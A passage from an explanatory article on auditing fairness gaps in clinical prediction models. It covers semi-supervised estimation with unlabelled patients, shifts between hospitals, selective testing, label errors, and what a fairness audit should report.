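The tuning results contain part of the missing comparison, because one of the weights they tried was zero, which switches off the adversary's effect on the features. That network had an overall recall of 0.648, equal to the figure reported for the final adversarial model and above the logistic regression's 0.630. The adversary is therefore not needed to explain the small gain in overall recall. The network also retained some information about age, since the adversary still identified the age group 62% of the time, compared with 47% for always guessing the most common group.

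### Using patients without a diagnosis

Hospitals usually have many more patients without a confirmed diagnosis than with one. The method in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, called Infairness, uses them to estimate a gap more precisely. It works separately in each group:

1. On the labelled patients, fit a model that estimates the chance of disease from the clinical model's score, its yes-or-no decision and other recorded facts, such as age or insurance.
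2. Use it to give every unlabelled patient a probability of disease, m.
3. Add up these probabilities for the patients whom the clinical model flagged, and divide by the total for everyone.

Writing D = 1 for a flagged patient and 0 for any other, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\text{TPR}} = \frac{\sum_i D_i \, m_i}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Suppose a group has 10,000 unlabelled patients. The clinical model flags 1,000 of them, and their average probability of disease is 60%, which makes 600 expected cases. The other 9,000 have an average probability of 2%, which makes 180. The estimated true-positive rate is 600 out of 780, or 77%.

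The probabilities don't have to be right for each patient. The yes-or-no decision is one of the inputs, so fitting makes the average probability among flagged labelled patients match the share of them who are sick, and does the same for unflagged patients. Errors within each set then cancel out when there are enough labels.

The main remaining uncertainty is about the missed cases. If the group has 400 labelled patients and 360 of them are unflagged, the 2% figure has a standard error of about 0.7 points. Raising or lowering it by that much moves the estimated true-positive rate to 71% or 84%. Unlabelled patients reduce this uncertainty only if the score and the other records help identify which unflagged patients are probably sick.

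The method assumes that the labelled patients are a random sample of the same population as the unlabelled ones, that the clinical model was trained on other data, and that each group has enough labels. An auditor may also label a fixed number of random patients from each group, which lets a hospital use more of its labels for a small group.

Jianhui Gao and Jessica Gronsbell, who developed Infairness, tested it on a model that detects depression from hospital records, using 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. Compared with using the labelled patients alone, Infairness reduced the variance of the estimated gaps between White and non-White patients by at least 43.5%. The intervals became about a quarter narrower, which would otherwise have required about 1,540 labelled patients. Neither method found a significant gap. In an audit of a chest X-ray model with 500 labelled images, Infairness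 reduced the variance of the estimated gap in true-positive rate between women and men by 61%, and the narrower interval pointed to a possible gap. Neither clinical model used fair representation learning.

An earlier method, by Disi Ji and colleagues, makes the stronger assumption that a curve of a particular shape links the score to the risk. In a simulation where this was false, the method underestimated the gap, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time with 400 labels. With 1,000 labels the rate was below 40%, because the intervals had narrowed around a wrong estimate. The rate for Infairness stayed close to 95%. With only 100 labels, and about 40 patients in the smaller group, the Infairness intervals were also too narrow, as were those from the labelled patients alone.

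### Unlabelled patients from another hospital or year

A hospital adopting a model might want to combine the developer's labelled patients with its own unlabelled ones. This breaks the assumption that both sets of patients come from the same population, and the resulting estimate can show a fairness gap that doesn't exist.

If the disease is twice as common in the group above at the new hospital but looks the same, the model still catches 77% of the sick patients. It now flags 1,566 of 10,000 patients instead of 1,000. Infairness, with probabilities learned at the first hospital, would count 60% of the flagged patients as sick, although the true share is now 77%, and would estimate a true-positive rate of 85%. If the second group also had a true-positive rate of 77% and its prevalence had not changed, the audit would show a false 8-point gap between the groups.

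In this case the hospital would do better to keep the developer's original figure, because a pure prevalence shift doesn't change true-positive rates. It does change the share of flagged patients who are sick, and Asiaee and Aryan consider gaps in that share much harder to correct without diagnoses from the new site.

If the mix of patients changes but patients with the same score and records have the same risk as before, the probabilities remain valid and Infairness can work. As with Asiaee and Aryan's prevalence correction, the unlabelled data cannot show whether this condition holds at the hospital. The same problem arises when the labels come from 2020 and the unlabelled patients from 2026. The safest solution is to diagnose a random sample of recent local patients from each group.

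### When doctors decide who gets a label

Many test sets contain labels only for patients doctors chose to test. Suppose that half of the women at a hospital have severe symptoms and half have mild ones. The model is wrong for 10% of the severe cases and 30% of the mild ones, so its true error rate for women is 20%. If doctors test 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones, the error rate among tested women is only 12%.

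Now suppose men have the same symptoms and the model makes the same errors on them, but doctors test half of the men with mild symptoms. The error rate among tested men is 17%. The model's error rate appears 5 points lower for women because doctors test fewer women with mild symptoms.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, deal with selective testing and a change of hospital together. Their starting point is a weighted average over the tested patients at the source hospital. Each patient's weight is

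$$\frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{source}}(x)} \cdot \frac{1}{\pi(x)}$$

where the first factor is how much more common patients with characteristics x are at the new hospital, and π(x) is the chance that a doctor tests such a patient at the source hospital.

If 80% of women at the new hospital have mild symptoms, each tested woman with mild symptoms gets a weight of (0.8/0.5) × (1/0.1) = 16, and each tested woman with severe symptoms gets 0.44. The weighted error rate is 26%, which is correct for the new hospital. But if the source hospital has 1,000 women, the 50 tested women with mild symptoms account for 80% of the total weight, so the estimate is uncertain.

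To make the estimate more stable, Ulichney and Coston also train a model to predict the error for each kind of patient. They average its predictions over the new hospital's unlabelled patients, then use the weighted source patients to correct the model's mistakes. Small errors in the weights and predictions then affect the estimate much less than they would with either method alone.

The method assumes that testing depends only on recorded characteristics, that patients with the same characteristics have the same risk at both hospitals, that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested, and that the source hospital has patients like those at the new one. The data can't confirm the first two assumptions. The first fails, for example, if a doctor orders a test because a patient looks unwell and nobody records that impression.

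Ulichney and Coston tested the method on intensive care records from the eICU database. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its average error at three others with different patients. When they simulated the outcomes and the testing, and so knew the true error, their estimates had the least bias at all three. With real laboratory tests, the true error was unknown, so the experiment could show only that the methods disagreed. For a heart failure marker, for example, the uncorrected error was significantly below their estimate at two of the hospitals. In further simulations, every method became biased when testing depended on an unrecorded factor or when the relation between characteristics and outcome changed.

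They suggest applying the method to subgroups but do not measure a fairness gap. An auditor could estimate a subgroup's true-positive rate by dividing the estimated share of patients who are both sick and flagged by the estimated share who are sick. The estimate would be least certain for a small subgroup, because the large weights would fall on fewer tested patients.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) argues that comparing groups in selected data can be invalid unless the researcher states an assumption about how the data were selected. It also warns that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness, even in representative data, if those data reflect real disparities between the groups.

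### When the labels themselves are wrong

A small rate of label errors can greatly distort a measured true-positive rate when the disease is rare. Suppose 5% of 1,000 patients are sick, and 2% of the healthy patients are wrongly labelled as sick. The test set then has 50 truly sick patients and 19 healthy ones labelled as sick. A model that flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones flags about 42 of these 69, so its measured true-positive rate is 61% instead of 80%. In a group where 20% are sick, the measured rate would be 75%. An audit would find a 14-point gap, although the model and the labels have the same error rates in both groups.

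Machine-made labels can also distort the statistical significance of a fairness gap. *False Confidence* (2026) examines models that outline structures in MRI scans of the neck. Experts had outlined some of the scans, and a model trained on those had outlined the rest. A new model trained on the same expert outlines tends to make the same mistakes as the labelling model, so scoring it against the machine-made outlines raised its measured overlap by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. It also made the difference between age groups statistically significant, which it was not against the expert outlines. The gap had not grown, but the scores varied less within each group, which made chance look like a less likely explanation.

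### What to report with a fairness gap

A reader can judge a reported gap only with the following information:

- The number of sick and healthy patients in each group of the test set. The total number of patients reveals little about a true-positive rate.
- Each group's own rates, with intervals, as well as the gap and its interval. For small groups, the interval should come from a method that suits small counts. Finding seven of nine sick patients is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 97%.
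- The smallest gap that the test could reliably have detected, so that "no gap found" does not pass for "no gap".
- Results on several splits of the data, with the same splits for every model and the spread of the differences between models. Splits should keep each combination of group and diagnosis in proportion. Yata and colleagues balanced only the diagnosis.
- A comparison with the same network trained without the fairness term.
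- Which data the researchers used to choose the decision threshold and the strength of the fairness term, and whether those labels are reliable. When Stanley and colleagues mislabelled only Hologic images, choosing the threshold on biased labels instead of clean ones also cut the true-positive rate from 0.94 to 0.84 for Fujifilm scanners and from 0.94 to 0.83 for GE scanners.
- Who or what produced the test labels, how patients came to have one, and what share of each group did.
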